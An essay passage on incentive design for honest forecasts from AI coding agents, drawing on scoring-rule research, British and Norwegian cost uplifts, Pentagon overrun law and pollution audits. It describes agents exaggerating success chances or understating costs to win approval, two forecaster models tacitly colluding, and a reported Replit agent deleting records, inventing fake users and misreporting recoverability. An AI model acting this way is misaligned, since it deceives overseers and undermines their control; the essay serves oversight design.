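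This is Boutilier's idea of subtracting the forecaster's own stake in the decision. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their model, every payment rule that keeps reports honest is a proper score minus a charge equal to the value of approval. The charge doesn't change which search indexes the engineer approves, since the 0.7 threshold already sorted them correctly, but it helps with migrations, where approval was worth too much for any threshold to work. The engineer can now approve migrations at 0.8 or above.

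The charge has to match what approval is worth to the agent. If the developer subtracts 5% instead of 9%, the remaining 4% still makes exaggerations of up to 0.2 worthwhile. If the developer subtracts 13%, approval becomes a net loss, and agents with plans between 0.4 and 0.6 will report just under 0.4 to avoid it. Boutilier shows that a decision maker who knows each of the forecaster's stakes only to within a range can halve the guaranteed limit on what the forecaster can gain by misreporting if they always use the same point in the range, such as the middle.

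Boutilier also considers experts who would rather not take part. A human expert who expects to lose money will stay silent unless the decision maker pays more or can insist on a forecast. An agent that chooses which plans to submit has a similar reason to hold some back, because even an honest forecast of 50% has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. The developer could offset this loss with a fixed reward of 0.25 per forecast, but the agent would then profit from submitting trivial plans that are certain to succeed.

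### Choosing at random and weighting the scores

An approval charge removes the agent's stake in approval, but plans that never run still produce no outcomes. As the two designs for the search index showed, even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy may then understate the better option's prospects. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but puts solar's chance at only one-third. The company pays for improvements to the forecast for whichever option it chooses.

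If the expert reports honestly, the company chooses wind. The expert has not improved the wind forecast, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 for the correction. The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths.

Chen and colleagues remedy this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing its score by that chance. Suppose the engineer builds the design with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. When the engineer builds the less favoured design, its score is multiplied by 1/0.05 = 20. Because this happens only one time in twenty, the score has the same average effect as one that always applies. The forecaster therefore does best to forecast both designs honestly, as if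 the engineer were going to build both.

Honest forecasts for the designs with a 60% and a 5% chance of success have a total expected Brier loss of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. Claiming that the better design has a 1% chance no longer avoids the 0.24, and raises the total to about 0.64. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

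The engineer can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen and the scores use the true probabilities. The engineer could also apply the method to single plans by running one in twenty of those that fall below the threshold. If the agent gains from approval, the approval charge is still necessary, because random choice only ensures that every forecast counts.

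Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the method on simulated agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent had private information about a set of urns, and a decision maker used their combined forecasts to pick one. With random choice and weighted scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision maker always picked the urn with the best forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the choice, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. These agents were too simple to reason about incentives, so manipulation doesn't require that ability.

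The problem is that the engineer must sometimes carry out a plan that everyone expects to fail. A migration with a 5% chance of success loses the company $7,500 on average, so running one in twenty such plans costs $375 per proposal. A large company might pay that for honest forecasts. But if the plan would delete the only copy of the customer records, even a 5% chance of running it is unacceptable, because no later payment can bring the records back. Chen and colleagues prove that the need to sometimes run bad plans is essentially unavoidable, because a forecaster has no reason to be accurate about an option that will never be tried.

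Lowering the chance to 0.1% makes the disaster rarer, but the score must then be multiplied by 1,000. The agent would go through about a thousand refused plans for each one that affected its score, and that one would bring an enormous reward or penalty. Training on such rare and extreme signals would take a lot of data. If a company charged the penalty to the agent's budget, no ordinary budget could cover it.

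### Paying with a share of the result

Without random choice, the decision maker can elicit much less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result, and a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. The only forecast the decision maker can reward without distorting the recommendation is the expected value of the recommended action. Also rewarding accuracy about, say, the chance of a particular side effect could distort the recommendation.

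The reason is that some actions are easier to predict than others, as with the two designs for the search index. An agent that earns more for accuracy would recommend a plan that is certain to fail over one with a 60% chance of success. The same happens with side effects. An agent that earns more for predicting downtime correctly will favour plans with predictable downtime, whether or not they are good.

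Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every workable rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. Suppose each share pays 0.1% of what the search index brings in, so that a share gains $6 if the index succeeds and loses $4 if it fails. An agent that holds shares earns most by recommending the most valuable plan.

The company can find out how valuable the plan is by selling the shares at rising prices, starting at 10 cents and adding 10 cents for each additional share. If the plan has a 60% chance of success, a share is worth $2 on average, so the agent buys about twenty and stops. The engineer can infer that the agent expects the plan to bring in about $2,000. Because this plan has only two possible results with known values, the engineer can also work out the 60% chance. If the plan could succeed, fail or succeed with an outage, the same purchase would be consistent with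 many combinations of probabilities.

This rule requires the company to put a value on every effect the plan might have. If nobody measures the slowdown of other services, a share in the result gives the agent no reason to avoid it. A separate stake in approval also distorts the agent's recommendation. An agent that holds 1% of the result and values approval at $20 will propose any plan that loses less than $2,000 on average, including a search index with just over a 20% chance of success. Raising its share to 10% moves that cutoff to 38%, close to the 40% needed to break even.

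Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts and conclude that, in general, none of them should be able to profit if the project does badly. For example, a company might pay a reviewing agent for every approved plan that fails, to reward scepticism. If that agent also influences which plans go ahead, it would gain by letting bad ones through.

### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) uses at least two forecasters, which avoids both random choice and the need to value every outcome. With two forecasters, each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's, so whatever one gains the other loses. The engineer takes the more favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best on those forecasts.

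Steering the engineer towards a predictable option no longer benefits a forecaster, because its rival can predict that option just as well. In the earlier example, one design has a 60% chance of success and the other has a 5% chance. If both forecasters claim that the better design has only a 1% chance, the engineer builds the worse one and each forecaster's net score is zero. If one of them switched to an honest 60%, the engineer would build the better design, and the honest forecaster would gain an average of 0.59², or about 0.35, at the other's expense. A forecaster that gives the worse design a 90% chance gets it built, but loses an average of 0.72 to an honest rival.

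Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the engineer chooses the best option and both forecasters are honest about it. An engineer who also wants honest forecasts for some of the other options need only choose at random among those they would be willing to carry out, so nobody has to risk deleting the only copy of the records. Hudson also proves that no rule that treats all outcomes and forecasters alike can achieve this unless the scores sum to a constant.

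In Hudson's experiments, small neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user chose one. The training signal included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first but then became much worse, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. These are toy experiments, and Hudson lists tests in more complex environments as future work.

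The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but two models trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes. If neither accounts for the reporting job that locks the customer table at 2:00 a.m., both will forecast a 95% chance of success, neither will lose anything to the other, and their agreement will make the forecast look more reliable than it is. Kaddour and colleagues' experiment suggests this danger is real, since three leading models usually made the same prediction about a task, and most of those shared predictions were wrong.

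Competition also fails if the forecasters have a common interest outside the score. Suppose both gain from approval, the engineer approves plans with an average forecast of at least 0.7, and a plan has a 30% chance of success. An agent forecasting alone would lose more from its accuracy score by claiming 70% than it would gain from approval. If two agents make the same claim, their penalties cancel out and both gain from the approval. Neither has a reason to switch to an honest 30%, because the engineer would then refuse the plan, and a forecaster gains nothing from a plan that never runs. The agents don't need to communicate to coordinate this way, since two copies of one model tend to give the same answer. The forecasters should therefore be models that gain nothing from approval, which rules out the agent that wrote the plan.

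### A payment rule for cost forecasts

Most of these rules deal with the chance of success, but an approver also needs to know what a plan will cost. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a suitable scheme in 1976. It came from the Soviet Union, where factory managers understated what they could produce so that planners would set them easy targets. Adapted to costs, the scheme pays

fixed bonus − β × stated cost + α × underrun − γ × overrun,

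where the underrun or overrun is the difference between the stated and the actual cost, and α is less than β, which is less than γ. (Here β and γ are rates per dollar, unrelated to the weights on accuracy and approval in Lovén and Tarkoma's model.) A high stated cost reduces the payment directly, and a low one makes an expensive overrun more likely.

To find the best figure, consider what happens if the agent raises its stated cost by $1. It loses β for certain. If the actual cost turns out higher than the stated one, the overrun is $1 smaller, which saves γ. Otherwise the underrun is $1 larger, which earns α. If P is the chance of an overrun, raising the figure pays as long as

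γP + α(1 − P) > β.

The agent should stop when the two sides are equal, at P = (β − α)/(γ − α). With α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, P is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so the agent states the cost it expects to exceed one time in three.

Suppose the agent believes a migration will cost between $30 and $60, with every value equally likely. There is a one in three chance that it will cost more than $50, so $50 is the best figure to state.

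| Stated cost | Chance of an overrun | Average deduction from the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 100% | $24 |
| $40 | 67% | $21 |
| **$50** | **33%** | **$20** |
| $60 | 0% | $21 |

The engineer should not read the figure as the average cost, which is $45, or as a safe maximum. The engineer can ask for a different figure by changing the rates. If β were raised to 0.5, the agent would report the cost it expects to exceed half the time, and if β were lowered to 0.26, it would report the cost it expects to exceed one time in ten.

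As with the scoring rules, a large enough reward for approval gives the agent a reason to understate the cost. Suppose the fixed bonus is $20, so that an honest agent breaks even on average, and the engineer approves only migrations with a stated cost of $40 or less. Stating $40 instead of the honest $50 costs the agent an average of $1, so it will state $40 if approval is worth more than $1. If the limit were $30, stating $30 would cost the agent an average of $4, so it would do this only if approval were worth more than $4.

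Multiplying all three rates by ten would make the penalty for lowballing ten times as large without changing the figure that an honest agent states. But the agent would then earn $2 for every dollar it came in under its stated cost and lose $8 for every dollar it went over, which would give it a strong reason to skip the final checks to make its forecast come true.

### Ofgem's menus

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, used a related scheme for the companies that run local electricity networks. These companies are monopolies, so Ofgem sets how much they may recover from customers over several years. Unlike an agent that wants approval, they have a reason to overstate their costs, because the network has to run anyway and a higher forecast can bring a larger allowance.

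For the five years from 2005, Ofgem compared each company's spending forecast with an estimate from its own consultants and offered a menu of contracts. A company with a low forecast received a smaller allowance but a fixed reward. It also kept a larger share of any saving and bore a larger share of any overspend. The table shows three of the contracts, with the consultants' estimate set at 100.

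| Company's forecast | Allowance | Company's share of savings and overspending | Fixed payment | Gain if the work costs 100 | Gain if it costs 120 | Gain if it costs 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 40% | +2.5 | **4.5** | −3.5 | −11.5 |
| 120 | 110 | 30% | +0.6 | 3.6 | **−2.4** | −8.4 |
| 140 | 115 | 20% | −2.4 | 0.6 | −3.4 | **−7.4** |

Whatever the work really costs, the company gains the most from the contract offered for an honest forecast. A company that expects to spend 100 gains 4.5 if it forecasts 100 and 3.6 if it forecasts 120.

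That holds only if the company can't influence the estimate of 100. In later rounds, Ofgem's cost models drew partly on the companies' own forecasts, so a high forecast could raise the estimate. Suppose a company that expects to spend 100 forecasts 110, and this raises Ofgem's estimate to 105. Its forecast is then only about 5% above the estimate, and it gains about 6.5 instead of 4.5. The company still incurs a penalty for forecasting above the estimate, but it gains more from the higher estimate than it loses to the penalty.

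Network companies spent less than their allowances in the price controls that began in 2013. Some of that may have been real efficiency, but inflated forecasts would have had the same effect. Ofgem dropped the menus from the controls that began in 2021 because they were complicated and companies could still benefit from high forecasts. Under the new rules, a company keeps a larger share of its savings where Ofgem can confidently estimate the costs from independent evidence. It also risks a penalty if it asks for more than it can justify.

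## Independent estimates and records of similar work

Ofgem's menus depended on an estimate that the companies could not influence. An engineer can check an agent's forecast in a similar way by looking at how earlier tasks turned out, or by getting a second forecast from someone who gains nothing from approval. Neither check relies on the agent's honesty, so both can help an approver who has no control over how the agent was trained.

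### Correcting a forecast from ten past tasks

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's result from the results of similar completed projects. Kahneman's curriculum expert did this when asked how long comparable teams had taken. Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, finding the distribution of their results, and placing the new project within that distribution. Planners then raise their estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, that is large enough to reduce the chance of an overrun to a level they can accept.

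Suppose a company has records of ten database migrations by the same agent. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

| Past migration | Forecast | Actual cost | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $19 | −5% |
| B | $50 | $50 | 0% |
| C | $30 | $33 | 10% |
| D | $40 | $46 | 15% |
| E | $25 | $30 | 20% |
| F | $60 | $78 | 30% |
| G | $35 | $49 | 40% |
| H | $20 | $32 | 60% |
| I | $45 | $81 | 80% |
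| J | $30 | $75 | 150% |

The agent now forecasts $40 for another migration. The engineer can choose among several uplifts:

| Uplift | Corrected forecast | Past migrations with a larger overrun | Chance that the next one has a larger overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $48 | 5 of 10 | 55% |
| 60% | $64 | 2 of 10 | 27% |
| 80% | $72 | 1 of 10 | 18% |
| 150% | $100 | none | 9% |

The figures in the last column are higher than the past record suggests because there are only ten past cases. If the new migration is like the others, its overrun is equally likely to take any of eleven places in the ranking. Only one of the ten past migrations overran by more than 80%, but two of the eleven places are above 80%, so an uplift of 80% has a 2 in 11 chance (about 18%) of being too small. If ten of a hundred past migrations had exceeded the uplift, the chance would be 11%.

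The right uplift depends on how much harm an overrun does. If the engineer can stop the work at any point, an even chance of an overrun may be acceptable. If stopping would leave the customer records in two formats, the engineer should budget $72 or more. A company that approves many migrations and wants the right total budget should use the average overrun, which is 40% here.

An agent can offset an uplift if training or experience lets it adjust its estimates. If the engineer always adds 60%, an agent aiming for a corrected figure of $40 can state $25. To prevent this, the engineer could use only the average cost of past migrations, which was $49. A lower forecast from the agent wouldn't change that average, but the engineer would lose the agent's information about this particular migration. A compromise is to adjust the average for something the engineer can count, such as the number of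 tables.

### How Britain sets its uplifts

Britain made reference class forecasting mandatory for large public projects in 2003. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, planners should adjust their estimates using data from past or similar projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi provided the first percentage increases for transport estimates in *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004). Planners of a British rail project had to add 40% if they accepted an even chance of an overrun, or 68% to reduce the chance to 10%. A line first estimated at £4 billion would need a budget of £5.6 billion or £6.7 billion.

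The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) enlarged the rail class from 46 projects to 355 and calculated uplifts for three stages of planning. The uplifts apply to the basic estimate, before any allowance for risk.

| Type of project | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun, at any stage | For a 20% chance, at the first outline | For a 20% chance, at the second outline | For a 20% chance, at the full business case |
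|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail (355) | 19% | 121% | 77% | 60% |
| Roads (977) | 16% | 108% | 64% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels (117) | 20% | 123% | 79% | 62% |
| IT (5,303) | 0% | 111% | 60% | 50% |

More planning did not change the typical overrun, but it made extreme ones less likely. The researchers suggest that planners stick too closely to their first estimate, and that only a minority of projects change greatly in scope before the final decision.

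The IT figures are probably the most relevant to an AI agent's work. The median IT project came in on budget, but the average overrun at the full business case was 42%, even excluding the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. An engineer who relied on the median would add no contingency to the estimates and would be badly short of money across many projects.

The rail uplift for an even chance of overrun fell from 40% to 19% when the reference class grew, so the choice of class matters a great deal. The researchers left out 5,294 Network Rail projects because most were small maintenance and enhancement jobs, with a median cost of £650,000. They recommended using data from around the world because Britain had only 18 suitable rail projects, and they considered a class of fewer than 20 too small.

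A company checking an agent's estimate for a migration may have to choose between comparing it with ten past migrations and comparing it with a thousand assorted coding tasks. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that basing estimates on past projects generally improved them, but only if those projects were similar enough to the new one. A narrower set of past projects is more similar to the new one but smaller. Some researchers try to avoid this trade-off by keeping a broad set and giving more weight to the most similar cases.

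In Britain, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), since replaced by a newer version, requires planners of larger projects to list and price specific risks in addition to applying uplifts. Planners can give the risk assessment more weight as a project advances. If it comes out far below the estimate based on past projects, they may have missed something.

### Whether British estimates became more accurate

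Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003 with 50 public projects from an earlier Treasury study. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Of the later projects, 62% finished within budget, against a target of 50%. Park also examined 68 American projects that did not use the method. Their budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% were.

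The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the improvement. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns, while the Treasury had studied public projects of many kinds. The later budgets also included the uplifts, and a larger budget reduces the overrun even if nobody forecasts any better. Individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the uplifts corrected the average much more than the individual forecasts. The Department for Transport also got a favourable result when it checked rail projects, where estimates that included uplifts and contingencies rose by an average of only 7% across the planning stages.

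Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method works against deliberate underestimates. Kahneman told Park that it does if an independent body makes the comparison, because past results don't depend on the forecaster's motives. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates, and that better incentives mattered more than better methods. Park's results fit Kahneman's view, but they can't show how many of the earlier estimates were dishonest. Promoters might also respond to an uplift by lowering their estimates further, as the agent did by stating $25.

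Uplifts can also stop good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, which found that reference class forecasting would have prevented some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the economic performance of the projects as a group. Britain's actuaries thought that very large allowances distorted comparisons between projects, according to Local Transport Today's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

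A uniform uplift penalizes honest forecasters. Suppose two agents each plan a migration that will cost $60. The honest agent forecasts $60 and the other forecasts $40. If the company's past work came equally from agents like these, the average overrun is 25%. Adding 25% raises the honest forecast to $75 and the low one to $50. An engineer with a limit of $70 would refuse the honest agent's plan and approve the other, even though the work is identical. If approval affects training, the honest agent will learn to lower its forecasts, and the company will have to raise the uplift.

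Separate records for each agent would solve this, since the honest agent's uplift would be zero and the other agent's would be 50%. But a new version of a model may forecast differently from the old one. A company that replaces its models every few months may never collect enough results to calculate a reliable uplift for any of them.

### Norway's external reviews

Since 2000, Norway has had outside consultants review the estimated costs of major state projects before Parliament votes on them. The consultants are under contract to the Ministry of Finance, and the agency proposing the project neither chooses nor pays them. Parliament usually approves a budget that has about an 85% chance of being enough. The agency running the project is given a lower target, with about a 50% chance of being enough, and needs permission to spend the difference. This reduces the agency's temptation to spend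 the full budget just because it is available.

Evaluations of the early projects found that about four in five finished within Parliament's budget, close to the intended 85%. The reviews may not fully explain this result, because Norway's overruns were already smaller than Britain's. James Odeck, a transport economist, had found an average overrun of only about 8% on Norwegian roads built in the early 1990s.

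In a 2017 study of Norwegian road projects, Morten Welde and Odeck found that cost estimates grew much more between the first proposal and the reviewed budget than they did afterwards. Suppose a road is first estimated to cost 100, the estimate has risen to 150 by the time consultants review it, and the road finally costs 153. The official overrun is 2%, but the road cost 53% more than expected by anyone who supported it because of the first estimate.

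Some of this early growth comes from towns asking for safer junctions or longer tunnels, so it is not all lowballing. But an early estimate can determine which roads get planned, and local politicians may have promised the road to voters by the time the consultants arrive. A review of the final budget doesn't stop promoters from using a low figure at the earlier decision. In 2005, Norway added an earlier review, held while the government is still choosing between solutions. Park's British figures also leave out increases during planning.

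An AI agent can also influence a decision before it submits a formal plan. It might tell a product manager that moving the customer records "should be a small job". The manager promises the new system to a client, and a week later the agent submits a careful plan to do the job for $400. A check of that plan would find nothing wrong, because the misleading forecast isn't in it. To catch this, the company would have to record the earlier forecast as well and compare it with the final cost.

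### The Pentagon's cost office

The Pentagon has had an independent group of cost estimators since 1972. A 2009 law made it part of a stronger office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose director needs Senate confirmation. The office makes its own estimates for major weapons programmes before they enter full development.

An independent estimate helps only if the approver is prepared to act on it. The independent estimating group already existed during the tight budgets of 1987 to 2002, but McNicol found that officials sometimes still accepted a programme's own low figure.

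Independent estimators can also be wrong for the same reason as the programme's own staff, because both work from the same design. The cost office estimated the cost of Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, before its approval in 2020. By 2024, the Pentagon expected the missile to cost 81% more than the approved baseline. Much of the increase came from the launch facilities, which needed far more work than planned in the early design.

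### Who pays the auditor

Factories in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors could lose business by reporting a violation. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 factories over two years.

About half the factories kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some factories soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

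Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. False reports often put the pollution just below the limit, much as agents with middling plans all report the lowest figure that wins approval. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the factory was not paying them.

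The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The reduction probably depended on the regulator's power to punish serious violations, including by closing a factory. The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements would have achieved alone.

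A company could unintentionally recreate the old Gujarat system by trying several AI reviewers for its coding agents and keeping the one that causes the fewest interruptions. This favours a reviewer that misses problems, even if none of them tailors its decisions to please the company. It would be safer for a security team to choose the reviewer and check a random sample of its decisions, including some of the plans it accepted.

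### Giving an agent its own record

The simplest way to use an AI agent's past results is to put them in its prompt. In MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan gave each model a short summary of its success rate on other tasks, its average stated confidence and how far it usually underestimated its token use. The average Brier score improved from 0.1835 to 0.1693, and the models underestimated their token use by less.

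Using each model's overall success rate as its forecast for every task would have scored about 0.165, slightly better than the models' forecasts with the card. The card therefore helped the models correct their general over- or underconfidence, but they still did not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones well enough to beat that constant forecast. Auction results improved very little for the same reason. Average profit per task was $0.085 without the card and $0.082 with it, and the gap from the best achievable profit narrowed only from $0.24 to $0.23.

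The agent also still chooses the final number after reading the card. An agent with a stake in approval could read that it usually overstates its chances and still state 95%. These models had no such stake, so the experiment shows only how a record affects sincere errors.

### Forecasting cost from execution data

Another option is to have something other than the agent make the forecast. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on records of agents' past runs. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six language models and tested the statistical model on tasks that were not used in training.

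TokenCast divides a run into segments and estimates how much text each one adds to the agent's working record. Text added early can greatly increase total token use because the agent rereads it at every later step. If the first part of a migration adds 10,000 tokens and 20 more steps follow, rereading those tokens adds 200,000 to the total.

For each model and set of tasks, the researchers compared TokenCast with the best of four other methods, one of which was the agent's own forecast. While the work was under way, TokenCast's average error in predicting the remaining cost was about 28% smaller. Before the task started, its error was 2.2% larger. The comparison is demanding because the best other method differed from case to case, but TokenCast still had no clear advantage when an engineer must approve a plan.

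TokenCast was better at showing how uncertain its early forecasts were. It gave ranges meant to contain the actual cost 90% of the time. On a set of repeated tasks, the ranges it gave before work began contained the actual cost 82% of the time, compared with 53% for the agents' own ranges. An approver might learn more from a realistic range of $20 to $90 than from a single forecast of $40.

### A second model that forecasts harm

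Developers have also built predictive guardrails, in which a model forecasts the consequences of each action before an agent takes it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four agents under three conditions: no forecasts, forecasts available on request as advice, and a gate that blocked any action with a high forecast risk. The table gives the agents' scores out of 100 on office-type digital tasks.

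| Agent | Safety without forecasts | Safety with advice | Safety with a gate | Task completion without forecasts | Task completion with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer here, while advice made two of them less safe. But agents used more than six times as many tokens with the gate as they did without forecasts. In simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three agents.

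The forecasts often missed risks, especially several steps ahead. Most steps were safe, so a forecaster could be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further. An overly reassuring second opinion can therefore make an approver less careful.

Using another company's model as the forecaster does not guarantee better forecasts. In the main tests, the same model acted as both agent and forecaster. With Qwen as the agent, the gate improved safety by 8.3 points when Qwen was also the forecaster, compared with 2.7 points when Gemini was the forecaster and 3.7 when DeepSeek was.

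Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more fundamental separation in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic, meaning it would have no goals to pursue in the world. Developers would train it to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. To check an agent, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and the system would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

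The estimator would consider several explanations of the evidence at once. Suppose it gives a 60% weight to a theory in which the nightly deletion job has a 0.1% chance of destroying live records, and a 40% weight to one in which the chance is 5%. The weighted average risk is about 2%. In a related 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues considered a more cautious rule that uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. That rule would put the risk at 5%, but it would also block more safe actions.

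Such an estimator would gain nothing from approval, so it would have no incentive to shade its forecasts. It could still be ignorant. The 2025 paper is a research proposal and doesn't test whether an estimator of this kind could forecast harm from capable agents. Unfamiliar actions would be the hardest to judge, and they are also where past records help least. Flyvbjerg notes that a reference class can't predict an outcome outside all precedent, and that a suitable class is hard to find for a new technology. (A city's first metro is a different matter, because other cities have built metros.)

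A second forecaster helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two unbiased cost forecasts each have a typical error of $10 and the errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about $7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is about $9.50. If both forecasters leave out the same $20 expense, averaging doesn't remove any of that error.

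Different information may therefore be more useful than a different model. Two models that read only the code will both miss the nightly reporting job, which a much simpler program could find in the database's log.

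## Checking forecasts against outcomes and imposing consequences

An independent estimate helps the engineer before a plan runs. After the plan runs, the company can compare the agent's forecast with the result and respond if its forecasts are repeatedly wrong. Governments and companies have tried this with weapons programmes, contractors and traffic forecasters, and it has worked much better in some cases than in others.

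### What a check needs

The company has to record the agent's forecast before anyone approves the plan, and keep that version. If the agent forecasts a cost of $40, raises the figure to $70 halfway through and then spends $70, it has met its latest forecast but not the one that won approval.

The forecast must also describe an outcome that the company can measure, preferably without the agent's help. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented 4,000 fake users to cover up the damage and wrongly told the investor using it that the data were unrecoverable. Someone who checked the job by counting records might have noticed nothing missing. Huang also points out that approvals usually cover single operations, while harm appears in their combined result. A log can list 47 approved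 steps without recording that result.

A missed forecast must have consequences, such as a change in what the agent may do next. Because a plan honestly given a 95% chance of success can still fail, the company needs enough results to distinguish poor forecasting from bad luck.

### How many tasks it takes

Suppose an agent claims a 90% success rate on routine tasks but really succeeds 80% of the time. The company wants a test that wrongly flags an accurate agent no more than 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. The standard formula for the number of tasks is

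n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance at each success rate.

With 69 tasks, the company would flag the agent if 12 or more failed. An accurate agent would average about 7 failures and reach 12 only 4% of the time. The agent that overstates its chances would average about 14, and the test would catch it 75% of the time. (That is slightly below the target because the formula is approximate and failures come in whole numbers.)

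| Claimed success rate | True success rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 253 |
| 90% | 80% | 69 |
| 90% | 70% | 20 |
| 95% | 75% | 14 |

Large exaggerations therefore show up fairly quickly, but halving the gap from 10 points to 5 almost quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. A company that runs five migrations a month would need 14 months to complete 69, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Rare harms take even longer to detect, as the nightly deletion job showed.

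The company can add up forecasts for different tasks and compare the total with the number of successes. If the agent gives 40 tasks a 95% chance of success and another 20 a 70% chance, it has predicted 38 + 14 = 52 successes. But an agent that is too cautious on easy tasks and too confident on hard ones could match that total, so the company should also check the hard tasks separately.

The formula assumes that the tasks succeed or fail independently. If one overlooked reporting job breaks ten migrations, those ten failures provide little more evidence than one would. The formula also ignores the selection effect, so a company that penalises every shortfall without first allowing for the shortfall that selection would produce will penalise some honest agents.

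### The American law on weapons overruns

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapons programme rises too far above its baseline estimate. The law distinguishes two kinds of breach.

| Type of breach | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

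Since 2009, the Pentagon has had to cancel a programme after a critical cost breach unless the defense secretary certifies, among other things, that the programme is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would meet the need. A programme that continues loses its most recent approval and must obtain it again.

For more than twenty years, the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment measured a programme's cost growth only against its current baseline. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Spiers (2010), in *The Effect of the Nunn–McCurdy Amendment*, explain that programmes could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline, without having to tell Congress. In 2006, Congress required cost growth to be measured against the original baseline as well. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon reported that costs had risen enough for a breach at 40 of its 85 major programmes, and that 25 of the 40 were more than 50% above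 their original baselines. But it did not have to report those 25 as breaches, because Congress had let it replace their original baselines with the ones in force in January 2006.

Few programmes have lost their funding as a direct result of a cost breach. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counted 74 breaches by 47 programmes from 1997 to 2009. Eighteen programmes breached more than once, and only one of those failed to win recertification. One missile-warning satellite system breached four times. Nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when a programme has fewer options to change its plans.

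The evidence that the law improved forecasts is weak. Gansler and colleagues found no significant effect between 1982 and 2006, although some other statistical work associates the law with smaller overruns. Breaches later became rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012. But the number of breaches also depends on which programmes the law covers and whether the Pentagon changes how many weapons it buys.

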